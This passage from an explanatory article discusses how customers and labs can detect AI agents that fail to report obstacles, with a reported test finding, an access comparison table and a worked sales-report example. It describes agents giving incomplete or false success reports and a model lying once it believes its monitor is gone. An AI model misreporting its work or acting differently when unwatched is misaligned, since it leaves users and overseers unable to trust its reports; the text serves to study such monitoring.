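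If the model had written in its raw reasoning that the monitor was gone, and that reasoning was still in its input when the programmer asked, a lie would be much more likely. The absence of such a sentence would prove little, especially with a model as hard to monitor as Astra.

### What a customer can see

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A customer with the same problem would have much less information about it than OpenAI.

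| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | A customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Raw | Raw, for the runs OpenAI supplied | A summary or nothing |
| Runs to compare | Millions | About 1,300 | The customer's own |
| Access to the model | Full, except for models it has locked away | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model in the attack | Through the API |
| Freedom to publish | Its own choice | Subject to OpenAI's redactions | Can publish its own logs |

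Suppose a customer asks an agent to update a sales report, but the file with the latest figures is missing. The agent uses last month's figures and answers, "I've updated the report." The summary of its reasoning contains only "I'll read the sales file and update the totals." The customer can find the problem in the tool results, which include an error for the missing file. The summary doesn't show whether the agent recognised the problem and failed to mention it, or never took the error into account.

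The customer can measure how often this happens by removing the file on purpose and running the task 50 times. If 15 of the answers don't mention the missing file, the rate is 30%. This test doesn't require access to the reasoning, and the customer can repeat it to see whether a new instruction lowers the rate.

OpenAI could also read the raw reasoning from those 15 runs. If 14 of them contained something like "The file is missing, so I'll use last month's", the agent had evidently noticed the problem, and telling it to report obstacles would be a sensible fix. If none of them mentioned it, a clearer error message might work better. Without the raw reasoning, the customer would have to try both fixes.
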